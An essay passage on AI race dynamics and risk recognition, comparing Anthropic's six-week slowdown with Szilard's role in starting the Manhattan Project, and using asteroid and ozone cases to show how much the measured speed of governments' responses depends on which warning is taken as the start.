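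In September, the statistician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Dario Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the only sensible thing to do is stop the car.

These critics judge the delay by how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's stated reason was to make its next model safer, and six weeks of security work could be valuable even if it doesn't postpone dangerous AI, though it is too soon for outsiders to tell. The forecasters also have strong views, since they want AI research to pause as soon as possible. Still, Anthropic has so far taken a step that people who share Amodei's concern consider small, even though he talks openly about the danger.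 He thinks stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

### When recognising a danger makes it worse

Recognising a risk has been dangerous before, because people feared that a rival would develop the technology first. After Leo Szilard saw that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, he worried that Germany would use it to build a bomb. In August 1939 he helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of this possibility. The letter helped start the American research that became the Manhattan Project.

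Germany never came close to a bomb, and by 1942 its army had given up hope of having one in time for the war. The Allies found good evidence of this in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Edward Teller's worry in 1942 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere did not end the project either. Moynihan notes that the work went ahead although scientists later concluded that they needed more research to be certain. Szilard's July 1945 petition against using the bomb on Japanese cities without warning had no effect.

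Szilard's fear was reasonable given what he knew, and it also led him to reduce the danger. He urged physicists outside Germany to keep their results secret. One result was that very pure graphite could serve as the material a natural-uranium reactor needs to slow its neutrons without absorbing too many of them. German scientists wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Someone would presumably have built nuclear weapons eventually without Szilard, because British scientists reached similar conclusions on their own in 1941. But the fear of a German bomb brought forward a technology that has threatened humanity ever since.

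AI companies have a similar history. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity was almost certainly going to develop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. In 2021 former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic. Anthropic's stated strategy relies partly on a leading AI company having more influence over policy. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic was using that influence badly, because a draft law it had circulated was weaker than a bill already before Congress.

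Whether these companies have increased the danger depends on what would have happened without them. Google was already investing heavily in AI, but it might have moved more slowly without competitors. But only a company building advanced AI could have delayed training it. No one can observe the alternative, so people who share a fear of AI reach opposite conclusions about whether it was right to found these companies.

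In both cases, what people believe about the danger affects how they act. Someone who thinks a technology is dangerous in anyone's hands has a reason to stop it, while someone who thinks it is mainly dangerous in the wrong hands has a reason to build it quickly. A campaign that convinces people only that AI will be extremely powerful could therefore lead some of them to build it.

### What a few cases can't settle

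It is tempting to compare how long each response took, but the answer depends on when one starts counting.

| Danger | Possible starting point | Response | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Lalande's calculation, 1773 | NASA's search goal, 1998 | 225 |
| Asteroids | The Alvarez hypothesis, 1980 | NASA's search goal, 1998 | 18 |
| Asteroids | Comet hits Jupiter, 1994 | NASA's search goal, 1998 | 4 |
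| CFCs | Molina and Rowland's warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 |
| CFCs | Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 2 |

Whether governments appear to neglect warnings or respond well to them depends on whether one chooses the early dates or the late ones. The responses also aren't comparable, because searching for asteroids doesn't deflect any, while the Montreal Protocol directly reduced the harm.

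Like the *Challenger* engineers, Molina and Rowland are famous partly because they were right. False alarms that governments sensibly ignored are harder to find, and dangers that people reduced without noticing are harder still. The officials of Ragusa may have prevented many epidemics, but nobody can list them. Looking for the person who recognised each danger leaves out the dangers that nobody recognised, so it makes recognition seem more necessary than it is.

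Several things changed at once in each case, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The ozone treaty, for example, followed a scientific warning, a frightening discovery and the prospect of profitable substitutes. With only four or five cases, any of these could look decisive. Most of the disasters would also have left survivors. The hole in the ozone layer, a 60-metre asteroid and Covid-19 were not existential risks, and governments may behave differently when they face one.

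Finally, no set of cases can include a failure that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it.
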